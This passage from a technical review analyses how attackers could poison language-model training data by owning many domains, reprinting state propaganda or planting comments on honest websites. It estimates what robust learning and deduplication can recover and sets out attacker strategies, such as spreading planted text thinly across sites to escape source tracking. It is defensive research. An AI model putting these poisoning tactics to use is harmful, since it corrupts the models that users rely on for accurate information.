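β can't be measured in the same way, because hostile owners don't identify themselves. What researchers can estimate is the β that a certain attacker could afford, as Carlini and colleagues did with domain prices. The unit itself is a convention, and the best choice is whatever the attacker in question can take over in one go: a registered domain for someone who buys expired websites, a host for someone who opens free blogs, an article for someone who times edits to Wikipedia. A guarantee calculated for one of these attackers doesn't carry over to the others.

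## When honest sources differ and their documents resemble one another

The theory assumes that honest sources all draw from nearly the same target distribution and that the samples from each source are independent. Neither assumption holds for websites. A recipe blog publishes different text from a law firm, and two pages from the recipe blog are more alike than two pages picked at random from the web. The honest deviation η is so large for websites that the worst-case limit of about η + β/√n is uninformative. A more realistic calculation suggests that keeping track of sources still helps, but that the benefit may stop growing after a few dozen pages per website.

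### How far apart websites are

Nobody can measure the total variation distance between two websites directly, because hardly any text appears on both. A classifier gives a lower limit, though. Suppose it has to decide which of two sources each text came from, and a researcher tests it on equal numbers from each. Let P and Q be the two distributions, and let S be the set of texts that the classifier assigns to the first source. Its accuracy is

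a = ½P(S) + ½(1 − Q(S))

so P(S) − Q(S) = 2a − 1. Total variation distance is the largest difference on any event, so it is at least 2a − 1. Guessing at random gives an accuracy of 50 per cent and a lower limit of 0, while an accuracy of 99 per cent proves a distance of at least 0.98.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a popular collection of articles for fake-news research. Its real articles all come from Reuters, and its fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. After deleting the agency's name, datelines and duplicate articles, Verma trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of words and word pairs, and its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 99.1 per cent. The differences ran through the whole style of the articles: "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to the other outlets.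 Deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered a similar classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.98 to 0.93.

Other news publishers are about as easy to distinguish. *Style-News* (Wang, Chang and Peng, 2024) found that every classifier tested could tell CNN from the Daily Mail almost perfectly, though all did worse with five publishers. *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018) identified the publishers of German-language articles with 98.4 per cent accuracy after removing publishers' marks and authors' names. About half of the articles came from Reuters, so the formula doesn't apply directly. But the press agency pressetext supplied more than a third. Even if every error had been on a pressetext article, the classifier would have misclassified only about 4.5 per cent of them, so the two agencies are at least 0.95 apart.

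Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared whole datasets that different developers had filtered from Common Crawl. One would expect these to be much more alike than single websites, since each mixes text from a huge number of them. A small language model could nevertheless often tell which dataset a single text came from. (Two machine learning researchers who tried to tell C4 from FineWeb managed only 63 per cent.)

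| Texts compared | Accuracy | Distance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| C4 and DolmaCC | 69.4% | 0.39 |
| C4 and FineWeb, formatting removed | 72.4% | 0.45 |
| C4 and FineWeb | 87.4% | 0.75 |
| DCLM and FineWeb | 99.2% | 0.98 |
| Reuters and flagged outlets | 99.1% | 0.98 |

Some of the distance between datasets comes from the developers' software. The program that extracted DCLM's text, for example, often inserts blank lines between sentences. Websites that pass through the same pipeline wouldn't differ in this way, but they would still differ in vocabulary and content.

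These are distances between sources, while η measures the distance from the target. A target halfway between two sources would be only half as far from each as they are from each other. With many sources, no target can be close to all of them. Suppose a classifier sorts texts from s sources into s piles with accuracy a, again on equal numbers from each. Averaged over the sources, the probability that a text lands in its own source's pile is a. For a text from the target, the probabilities of landing in the s piles add up to 1, so they average 1/s. The average distance between the sources and the target is therefore at least a − 1/s, whatever the target is.

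Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell which of six parts of the RedPajama corpus a text came from, and it was 98.25 per cent accurate. The parts were two web crawls, arXiv, GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. If each part is a source, η is at least 0.82. For a hundred websites that a classifier could distinguish with 90 per cent accuracy, η would be at least 0.89.

These figures treat a whole document as one sample. If each sample is a single token, η is much smaller, because small differences add up over a document. Two sources that differ by only 0.05 per token would produce 840-token texts that are easy to tell apart if the tokens were independent. But the worst-case limit is hardly more useful with η = 0.05. For β = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the adversary's term is about 0.000035, less than a thousandth of η. Pooling all the data without any protection would keep the estimate within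 0.01 of the average honest source, apart from chance error.

### What the target distribution would be

Pooling looks good here because the comparison measures error from the average honest source, but the theory allows other targets. A web corpus has no target as obvious as the one in Qiao and Valiant's example, where the company wanted to learn what people in general mean by a typo.

The target could be the average over all honest documents, in which large websites dominate, or the average over all honest websites, in which a personal blog counts as much as Wikipedia. Developers who sort pages by topic or format, as Wettig and colleagues proposed, instead choose the blend that produces the best models, so their target depends partly on what they want the model to do.

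Honest curators' choices make a large difference to a corpus. C4 and FineWeb come from the same archive and went through similar filters, yet the total variation distance between them is at least 0.75, or at least 0.45 without formatting. An adversary who wrote 1 per cent of a merged corpus could move it by at most 0.01. The adversary could still do harm, because they can design their text to teach a model a particular falsehood, which ordinary filters aren't designed to do. Total variation distance from some ideal corpus is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker has achieved.

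Mansour and Heckel also trained a small model on each of seven datasets and one on an equal mixture of them. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on C4 and 39.2 on FineWeb, while the model trained on the mixture had 32.8 on C4 and 34.8 on FineWeb. The mixture was a good compromise overall. The model trained on it came second on each of the seven datasets, behind the model trained on that dataset, and first on two outside benchmarks.

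A sensible target for studying poisoning is the average of the honest sources, weighted as the developer chooses. The error is then the difference between what the learner estimates and what it would have learned from the honest data alone. Honest deviations from this average cancel out by definition, so they can't all point the same way, as they do in the worst case. If most honest websites repeat the same mistake, the model will learn it, but the adversary isn't responsible. If the target is instead the truth, such shared mistakes count fully as error, and filtering by agreement won't remove them.

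### Sources that vary around an average

Even when honest sources' deviations cancel out, they make an adversarial source harder to detect. The following calculation illustrates this but is not a theorem from the literature.

Take one event, such as "a page about headaches mentions a certain drug". Suppose that its probability varies at random between honest websites, with mean p and standard deviation τ. A website then supplies n pages that are independent given its own probability. The share of pages on which the event occurs varies between websites for two reasons: the websites really differ, which contributes a variance of τ², and each has a limited number of pages, which contributes about p(1−p)/n. The standard deviation of the share is therefore about

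√(τ² + p(1−p)/n)

As before, false batches that lie within about one standard deviation of the mean don't stand out. If the honest shares follow a bell curve, an adversary with a fraction β of the websites can shift the average by an amount of order

β√(τ² + p(1−p)/n)

When all honest websites are alike, τ is zero and the floor is the usual β/√n. When they differ, the floor can't fall below about βτ, however many pages each website supplies. With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, that limit is about 0.001. This is still lower than the 0.005 that a sample-level adversary with the same share could force, so the source labels still help somewhat.

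### Effective batch size

The same calculation describes how much the documents within a website resemble each other. Pick two pages from one random website and record for each whether the event occurs. Let ρ be the correlation between the two results. It is 0 if knowing one result does not help to predict the other, and 1 if the two always agree. In this model,

ρ = τ² / (p(1−p))

Honest sources differ in how often an event occurs exactly when documents from the same source resemble each other on that event. For example, if some websites mention a drug often and others rarely, then finding the drug on one page makes it more likely to appear on the next page from the same website.

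Writing the variance with ρ instead of τ gives p(1−p)(1+(n−1)ρ)/n. This is the variance that a batch of

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent samples would have. This number is the effective batch size, and it can never exceed 1/ρ. For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, it is about 20. With β = 0.01 and p = ½, the floor rises from about 0.00005 to about 0.0011. Keeping track of sources then lowers the floor by a factor of about 4.5 compared with a sample-level adversary, instead of a factor of 100.

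| Correlation ρ | Effective batch size for 100 pages | Effective batch size for 10,000 pages | Floor for 10,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 909 | 0.00017 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |

With ρ = 0.05, a website with 10,000 pages is worth barely more than one with 100. Crawling websites more deeply would therefore do little to limit an attacker, although it would provide more text. The skew in website sizes, with a few huge and most tiny, also matters less than it seemed, because the huge websites lose most of their advantage.

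The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and there seems to be no published measurement of ρ for websites. A single value wouldn't be enough, because ρ depends on the event. If two sources are equally common and their probabilities for an event differ by D, then τ is D/2 and ρ is at least D². For the event "the classifier attributes this article to Reuters", Verma's accuracy gives a ρ of at least 0.96, so ten thousand Reuters articles give about as much information on that question as one. For the event that best separates C4 from DolmaCC, ρ is at least 0.15. These events are extreme because the classifiers were trained to separate the sources as well as possible. The frequency of a common word like "the" would presumably have a much lower ρ.

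Indirect evidence also suggests that pages from one website resemble each other. *Efficient Hierarchical Domain Adaptation for Pretrained Language Models* (2021) reports how much better GPT-2, an early language model, predicts text from particular websites after extra training on website text. On the employer-review website glassdoor.com, where many pages follow a standard form, perplexity fell from 20.7 to 7.5. On the news website csmonitor.com, it fell only from 29.4 to 24.8. Some of this improvement may come from learning about web text in general, so the figures can't be converted into a value of ρ, but they suggest that ρ varies a lot between websites.

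Older or newer pages from the same website may not help much either. When Verma trained the classifier on earlier articles and tested it on later ones, it distinguished the two groups nearly as well as before. The publishers' styles hardly changed over the roughly two years of data.

Some kinds of repetition reduce the effective batch size without capping it. If a website publishes each text five times but the texts are otherwise independent, its effective batch size is n/5, which keeps growing with n. Deleting duplicates solves this problem, but it doesn't help when a website's pages share a point of view or a subject, because the pages aren't copies and the differences between websites are real.

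### Unusual honest websites

The floor of βτ relies on honest websites following a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. On the web, extreme but honest websites are common. A learner that knows only the standard deviation τ can't rule out such websites, so the adversary can cause a larger error.

Suppose that 99 per cent of websites mention the drug on 30 per cent of their pages about headaches, and 1 per cent mention it on 80 per cent. The 1 per cent may be honest pharmacies, in which case the honest average is 0.305, or the work of an adversary who sells the drug, in which case it is 0.300. The data are the same either way, so the best answer is 0.3025, which is off by 0.0025 in both cases. The standard deviation τ is at most about 0.05 here, so if the websites' rates had followed a bell curve, the minimum error would have been only about 0.0005.

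Unusual sources that make up a fraction β of the total can differ from the rest by about τ/√β without raising the standard deviation above τ. They shift the average by about τ√β, and the learner can't tell whether to count them. For β = 0.01, this shift is ten times βτ. Larger batches don't help, since the learner already knows exactly what each website publishes but not which websites are honest.

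A learner could reduce τ by comparing each website only with similar ones, such as pharmacies with other pharmacies. But an attacker can choose which group to imitate. Adding 20 false websites to a group of 200 raises β to 9 per cent within that group, even if β is negligible for the web as a whole. Strict filtering also removes honest websites that are unlike the rest, and these may be the only sources on their subject.

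### When one classifier cannot suit every source

Classification has the same difficulty. Konstantinov and colleagues say that different distributions make the problem "much harder", and Qiao showed how much harder with a very small example in which honest users all label inputs by the same rule but receive different inputs.

Suppose there are two possible messages. All users except Ann and Bob receive only the first, which everyone agrees is not spam. Ann and Bob receive only the second, which Ann labels "spam" and Bob labels "not spam". One of them is lying, but no other user has data that could show which. A single classifier must agree with one of them, and if it agrees with the liar, it is wrong on every message the honest one receives. Collecting more data from each user doesn't help, because Ann and Bob would just repeat the same labels.

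This is why Qiao's learner gives each user a separate classifier, so whichever of Ann and Bob is honest gets a correct one. The same conflict could arise if two websites contradict each other on a subject that no other website covers.

This impossibility result is about the worst-off honest user. With a million users, a wrong decision about Ann and Bob raises the average error by only one in a million, so the result is compatible with the much lower floors for average error. It matters most to people who care about a rare subject.

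Separate classifiers don't require each user to supply enough data to learn alone. Qiao's algorithm works in rounds:

1. Find one classifier that fits all the labels from at least nine tenths of the remaining users.
2. Test it on fresh data from each user. Those for whom it is accurate keep it and leave the pool.
3. Repeat until adversaries could make up more than a tenth of the remaining users, and then train a separate classifier for each of them.

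In each round, with high probability, at least half of the users in the pool are honest and get an accurate classifier, so the pool shrinks quickly. If the number of users m is not much larger than the VC dimension, the total data needed is βm + ln m times what a single user would need, leaving out constant factors. For 1,000 users and β = 0.01, this is about 17 times, compared with 1,000 times if everyone trained alone.

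Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, also allow honest sources to have different distributions, but they ask what an attacker can always achieve. Their attacker controls some of the sources and can avoid notice by sending only samples that those sources might honestly have sent. For each sample, the attacker draws a candidate and simulates the rest of the data collection and training. The attacker sends the candidate if the resulting model makes the mistake it wants, and otherwise draws another.

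An attacker who fully controls a random fraction β of the sources can raise the probability of a given mistake from μ to at least about μ^(1−β) just by choosing which true examples to send. With β = 0.1, a 5 per cent chance becomes 6.7 per cent. A chance of one in a million becomes about four in a million, so the attack achieves little when the learner has enough good data to be almost certain of the right answer. The bound holds even when all honest sources are identical, so it doesn't measure how much harm their differences do. Checking each sample for plausibility can't stop this kind of poisoning, because the attacker's examples are all true.

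### Learning several models

If sources fall into groups, a learner can try to fit one model per group. *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (Jain, Sen and colleagues, 2023) does this for linear regression, again with film ratings as the example. The learner must estimate separate weights for every group of users with similar tastes that makes up at least a fraction α of all users.

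The algorithm picks one user with a moderate number of ratings and repeatedly improves an estimate for that user's group. At each step, it uses the many users with only two or so ratings to work out which directions of change matter. It then finds other users with a moderate number of ratings whose data imply a similar change, and averages over them. Repeating this from different starting users produces a list of about 1/α models, up to logarithmic factors. For each large group, at least one model on the list is close to the truth. A user needs only about log(1/α) ratings to identify the model that fits best.

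This tolerates groups whose ratings follow no sensible pattern, but it still assumes that each batch contains independent samples from some distribution. The algorithm by Das, Jain, Kong and Sen allows adversarial batches, but Jain and colleagues note that it needs larger batches and more data. In either case, an adversary with enough sources could get its own model onto the list. This doesn't harm honest users, because they choose the model that fits their own ratings, but a developer who wants one language model for everybody has no such simple way to choose.

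### Differences that training cannot average away

Research on Byzantine-robust training gives the most precise account of what differences between honest sources cost a single shared model. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, measure how much the honest machines' gradients differ with two numbers, G and B. The average squared distance between an honest machine's gradient and the honest mean is at most

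G² + B² × (squared length of the mean gradient)

Roughly, G measures how much the honest machines disagree about which model is best, and B measures how much the sizes of their gradients vary. When a rule such as a median or a trimmed mean combines the gradients, the squared error of the result is at most κ times the average squared spread of the honest gradients, where κ depends on the rule. No rule can have a κ below β/(1−2β), which is 0.125 for β = 0.1.

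During training, the mean gradient should shrink towards zero as the model approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it. Ruan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, its squared length can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of

κG² / (1 − κB²)

and that standard methods reach this limit. Since κ is at least about β when β is small, the gradient itself can remain as large as about G√β. This has the same form as the τ√β for unusual honest websites.

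Random variation in gradients computed on small samples adds a similar error, but the machines can remove it by averaging their gradients over many rounds. Averaging doesn't remove the part that depends on G, just as extra pages don't remove τ. The limit applies to methods that use only the machines' messages. A developer with a small set of trusted data could compare the messages with it, but Ruan and colleagues don't analyze such methods.

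If G is zero, this floor disappears, even though the sources may still differ. G is zero when one model is the best for every honest source. A large language model may come fairly close to this, because it predicts each token from the text before it, and that text often reveals what kind of website it came from. The model can then predict "featured image" after a blogger's opening and a weekday after a Reuters one, and the two predictions don't conflict.

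Actual models fall short of this. *Paloma* (2023) compared how well language models predict text from 100 websites and found that models trained mostly on Common Crawl had erratic weaknesses on particular sites, which may mean they had never learned some of those sites' features. Context also doesn't always reveal the source. A short question about a headache drug could come from almost any website, so honest sources' answers to it still differ, and an attacker's answer can pass for one of them.

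## When sources copy, share an owner or carry an attacker's text

The theorems hold even when hostile sources collude, for example when a thousand websites publish the same lie at once. But they also require three things that are not safe to assume on the web: the honest sources are independent of one another, they contain none of the attacker's text, and the learner does not underestimate the number of hostile sources.

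### One owner with many domains

The Pravda network is a well-known attempt to reach language models through many websites at once. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. It consisted of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in several languages and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into training data than to win human readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the network writes nothing of its own and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

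If each of the 190 websites has its own registered domain, the network owns about 0.0006 per cent of the 33.1 million domains in a recent Common Crawl archive. If a single crawl had captured all 3.6 million articles, they would have made up 0.17 per cent of its pages, about 300 times the network's share of domains. Both shares are small, but the network's effect on any given question depends on its share of the websites that cover the subject.

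Suppose 50 websites write about an obscure laboratory. Twenty are honest, and 10 per cent of their pages on the laboratory mention weapons. The other 30 belong to one owner, and 90 per cent of their pages on it mention them. The median is now 90 per cent, so a filter that measures distance from the median treats the honest websites as outliers. A rule like Konstantinov and colleagues', which trusts a source if it agrees with at least half of the others, also fails. Each of the owner's websites agrees with 29 of the other 49, and each honest one with only 19, so the learner drops all 20 honest websites and estimates 90 per cent. Pooling all the pages would have given 58 per cent, if each website had equally many.

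An attacker can outnumber 20 honest websites by registering 21 domains, which costs $210 a year at $10 per domain. The learner then needs outside information, such as a small amount of trusted data, to tell which group is honest.

If somebody discovered that the 30 websites had a common owner, the learner could count them as one source, and β would fall from 60 per cent to under 5. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, and its developers knew of no earlier model for which this had been done. Such a blocklist works only against networks that investigators have already exposed.

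The hostile share can also grow because honest publishers leave. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. (With control ratings from 2022 instead of 2025, it rose from 33 to 82 per cent.) The last jump in this share happened mostly because publishers blocked crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

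State media made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, but their share is much larger in some small languages: 17.8 per cent in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. State outlets aren't necessarily adversaries; their 7.7 per cent share in Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from independent public broadcasting. But controlled outlets supply about a tenth of all Uyghur pages, and the number of governments behind them is much smaller than the number of websites.

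### Disputes over the effect

Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda network has influenced chatbots. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland, and found that only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported the disinformation. Eight per cent cited a Pravda website, usually without endorsing the claim. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts meant to get around safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false.

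Nearly all the citations of Pravda websites came in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce, rather than to manipulation. These explanations overlap in the batch model, because a modest number of domains can push β above one half on a question that few honest sources cover. Alyukov and colleagues also note that somebody can create data voids deliberately.

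*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of these citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids don't explain most of the exposure. Exposure also didn't rise before the election, and the report attributes it mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

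Both audits tested assistants that search the web while answering. A page they cite may never have been in their training data, so the audits are weak evidence for or against poisoning. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested training directly by giving a small open model extra training on news that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 examples, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. However, the extra training concentrated on this material, whereas a pretraining corpus would mix the same text with far more other text.

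### One text on many honest websites

Waight and colleagues also looked for state-coordinated text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls. They compared its documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that the government had scripted and about 200,000 from an official study app. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the study's companion page, a match required a substantial overlap in five-word sequences. In total, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the dataset's Chinese part, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political institutions, up to 24 per cent matched.

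Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking all those domains would leave most of the text in place. Many of the other websites may have honest owners who reprinted something they had read, but those sites would still not be independent sources.

Reprinting is routine in journalism everywhere. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, studied 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 news outlets published between 2017 and 2019. Their software linked 18.9 per cent of the articles to a nearly identical one in another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample was about 28 per cent of the full collection and many partners were missing from it. They sorted 150 linked pairs by cause:

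| Why the texts matched | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets used the same news-agency story | 52 |
| The outlets had the same owner | 40 |
| One outlet had licensed the article | 22 |
| Both reproduced a press release | 8 |
| One republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match, for example two login pages | 27 |

To see how much copying costs the learner, suppose each independently written report of an event has its own random error. If m websites form groups of identical copies with sizes c₁, c₂ and so on, the error of their average has the same variance as the average of

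m² / (c₁² + c₂² + …)

independent reports. This is the effective number of sources. If 50 of 100 websites reprint one agency story and the other 50 write their own, it is 10,000/(2,500 + 50), or about 4. Any mistake in the agency story receives half of all the weight. Keeping only one copy of it leaves 51 independent reports, so the learner does much better after discarding half the data.

A little copying doesn't invalidate the theorems. The adversary may copy honest batches, so the learner can count one website in each group of copies as honest and the rest as the adversary's. If β is 1 per cent and another 10 per cent of websites are pure copies, the guarantees hold with β at 11 per cent, but are about 11 times weaker. In the agency example, 49 of the 100 websites are surplus copies. Adding two hostile websites would bring the number counted as the adversary's to 51 out of 102, exactly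 half.

News websites mix reprints with their own articles. If the learner counts every website that ever reprints anything as corrupted, it could have almost no honest sources left, even though much of the text on those websites is original. The learner could treat each story as a separate learning problem, but it would then have far fewer samples per source.

### What deduplication repairs

Deleting near-copies undoes much of this damage. Metales and colleagues tested their software on 200 articles they had edited the way newspapers edit agency copy, by removing the credit and the first line and cutting the last 30 per cent. The software linked 92 per cent of these to their originals. It linked none of the versions that three language models had reworded, even though the models had been instructed to keep every fact, name and number.

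Such rewrites can be more persuasive than plain copies. Metales and colleagues gave language models false claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 per cent of the claims after one report, 76 per cent after three identical reports and 100 per cent after three reports in different words. The smaller phi4 accepted 21 per cent after one report and 90 per cent after three identical ones. Adding a note that the identical reports all came from one story stopped Gemini from accepting any of the claims, but hardly affected phi4. The models read these reports in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of repetition in pretraining.

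Metales and colleagues also tried to detect rewrites by checking whether a later report named any people, places or organisations that were missing from an earlier one. This separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognised only 17 per cent of real articles that shared a source with another. In a test on real news with inserted claims, they combined both detectors and showed phi4 only one report from each group. The share of lies it accepted fell from around 60 per cent to 9 per cent for copies and 14 per cent for rewrites, but only to 34 per cent when the rewrites contained invented details. The method does not work against outlets that coordinate a lie without copying each other, a case the batch theory can handle as long as those outlets remain a minority.

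The amount of duplication left in a corpus also depends on whether developers look for it within each crawl or across crawls. The FineWeb corpora remove duplicates only within each crawl. Li and colleagues calculated that also removing duplicates between crawls would cut their 118 million state media articles to 58 million. For *K2-V2* (2025), developers searched for near-copies across 99 crawls and their curated datasets together, and kept one document from each group. An attacker who leaves a page online for years gains more weight in a corpus deduplicated only within crawls than in one deduplicated across them.

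Copying varies between languages too. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a report on Armenian language models, deduplication removed 22.4 per cent of documents from an Armenian news corpus but only 0.9 per cent from a Russian collection gathered by the same crawler. Counting documents would therefore exaggerate the number of independent reports much more in the Armenian corpus than in the Russian one.

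### Websites that use the same language model

Reprints leave matching passages, but two website owners who ask the same language model the same question can publish the same mistake in different words without having seen each other's sites.

This could affect a large part of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of pages in Common Crawl that contain text a language model wrote or edited, after correcting for the errors of detection software. The share rose from almost nothing before 2022 to about 24 per cent in August 2026, and it was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. It was 27.5 per cent among the websites with the fewest important links and 11.6 per cent among the best connected. The two least connected groups accounted for 79 per cent of the growth. They contain 99 per cent of all domains, which is why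 the web seems to offer millions of independent sources.

The formula for copies gives a rough idea of how much reliance on one model could reduce the effective number of sources. Suppose a share g of websites takes its answer to some question from one model, which always gives the same answer. The effective number of sources cannot exceed 1/g², however many websites there are. If g is one quarter, the limit is 16. If that quarter were split equally among four models with unrelated errors, the limit would be 64.

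These figures are illustrative and probably pessimistic for most questions. Visokay and colleagues measured how common machine-written text is, but not how often it repeats the same errors. Their 24 per cent includes pages that people wrote and a model edited, where the facts may still come from the page owner. The formula also matters only for answers that a model consistently gets wrong. For those answers, ordinary deduplication can't fix the problem, because the pages share little wording. A poisoned model could also spread its errors into later corpora through honest people who use it to write.

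### Planted text in every batch

An attacker can also put text on someone else's website, for example in a comment. The theory assumes that honest batches are unaltered, and without this assumption the benefit of larger batches can disappear.

Let γ now stand for the share of planted text in every honest batch. Each sample comes from the website's own distribution with probability 1−γ and from the attacker with probability γ. Take two coins that land heads with probabilities

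½ − γ/(2(1−γ)) and ½ + γ/(2(1−γ))

If the true coin is the first, the attacker makes all planted samples heads. Each sample in the batch then lands heads with probability

(1−γ) × [½ − γ/(2(1−γ))] + γ = ½

If the true coin is the second, the attacker plants only tails, and the result is again ½. In both cases every batch consists of independent tosses of a fair coin, so no batch looks unusual. The learner's best answer is ½, which is wrong by γ/(2(1−γ)), or about γ/2 when γ is small. This minimum error does not depend on the batch size n or the number of batches.

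| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker owns 1% of sources | 0.00035 | 0.000035 | 0.0000035 |
| Attacker plants 0.1% of the text in every source | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

In the second row, the attacker writes a tenth as much text and owns no websites, but the error floor is higher at every batch size shown. This attacker is the sample-level adversary, and source labels are useless against it. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies a weaker attacker, whose samples are shifted versions of honest ones. More data can sometimes remove the error from such shifts, but someone who can write anything in a comment isn't restricted to them.

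The original model can treat planted text only as the deviation it allows in honest sources. If a share γ of a website's text is planted, the site's distribution lies within γ of its untouched distribution, so the guarantees hold with η = γ. The error bound is then of order γ, which pooling would also achieve against planted text alone. Some newer theory includes this kind of attack explicitly. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026) describes work by Aliakbarpour and colleagues on estimating averages when an adversary corrupts some batches completely and contaminates samples in the others.

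If only a share φ of websites contains planted text, and φ is well below one half, the clean websites provide a comparison. A rough calculation, in the same spirit as the one for false batches, puts the damage at about

φ × min{γ, 1/√n}

Suppose 10 per cent of websites contain planted text and each website supplies 10,000 independent samples, so that chance variation is about 1 per cent. If 20 per cent of the text on the affected websites is planted, a learner that pools all the text can have an error of about 0.02. Tracking the source of each sample reduces the error to about 0.001, because the affected websites stand out. If only half a per cent is planted, the error is about 0.0005 with or without source labels. Against a learner that tracks sources, an attacker with a limited amount of text therefore does best by spreading it thinly across websites.

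### How much planted text could reach a corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments planted on other people's websites would end up in training data. They searched 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They then replaced existing comments with planted text averaging 37.5 words, using stored copies of such pages rather than real websites, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for *Olmo 3*.

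| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for length, repetition and similar faults | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5 per cent of the pages. They let through only slightly more of the pages with their original comments, 7.2 per cent, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons other than the planted text. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues tested this separately. A planted claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of documents, whereas a nonsense trigger word survived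 in only 6.7 per cent.

Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13 per cent (0.15 per cent in their introduction) with Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent of the documents available for *Olmo 3*. By this measure, comments reach about twice as many documents as an attacker could by rewriting all of Wikipedia. But the first figure is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach a corpus, while the second is a share of documents that did. Only about 15 per cent of the documents crawled for *Olmo 3* passed even the early filters. At that rate, pages with a surviving comment would make up nearly 0.9 per cent of the remaining documents, so the comparison may understate how far comments could reach.

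Other assumptions make the 0.13 per cent estimate too high. It assumes that the attacker succeeds on every page with comments, but in a larger count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23 per cent of such pages accepted comments without an account. Websites may also block automated posts in ways that a stored copy doesn't show, and moderators may delete comments before a crawler arrives. The estimate is also based on Common Crawl and one particular set of filters. AI companies' own crawlers may differ from Common Crawl, and other developers' filters could let through more or less.

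Even that attacker would supply only a small share of the text. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, or 6 per cent of an average document in the *Olmo 3* pool. If 0.9 per cent of documents contained one such comment, planted text would make up about 0.05 per cent of all tokens. At that share, the floor for nearly fair coins is about 0.00025, roughly seven times the floor for an attacker who owns 1 per cent of sources with 10,000 independent samples each. Graf and colleagues measured effects in training experiments at even smaller shares of planted text.

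How much source labels could help depends on how the data is divided into batches. If each website is a batch, many batches contain no comments and can serve as a clean comparison. *Olmo 3* groups its data by topic and quality, which offers no such comparison because nearly all of the groups could contain planted comments.

Advertisements didn't give the attacker a way to insert text into the training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. On 10,000 pages they loaded in a browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the text outside those frames came from an advertiser. They didn't test sponsored articles or other advertising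 that the website's owner places directly.

Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could protect the batches again by treating comments separately from a page's own text. The page would then be an untouched batch once more, and each commenter could count as a source. But an account on a comment page usually costs even less than a domain, so one person could easily open enough accounts to become the majority.

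## Average damage and targeted damage to language models

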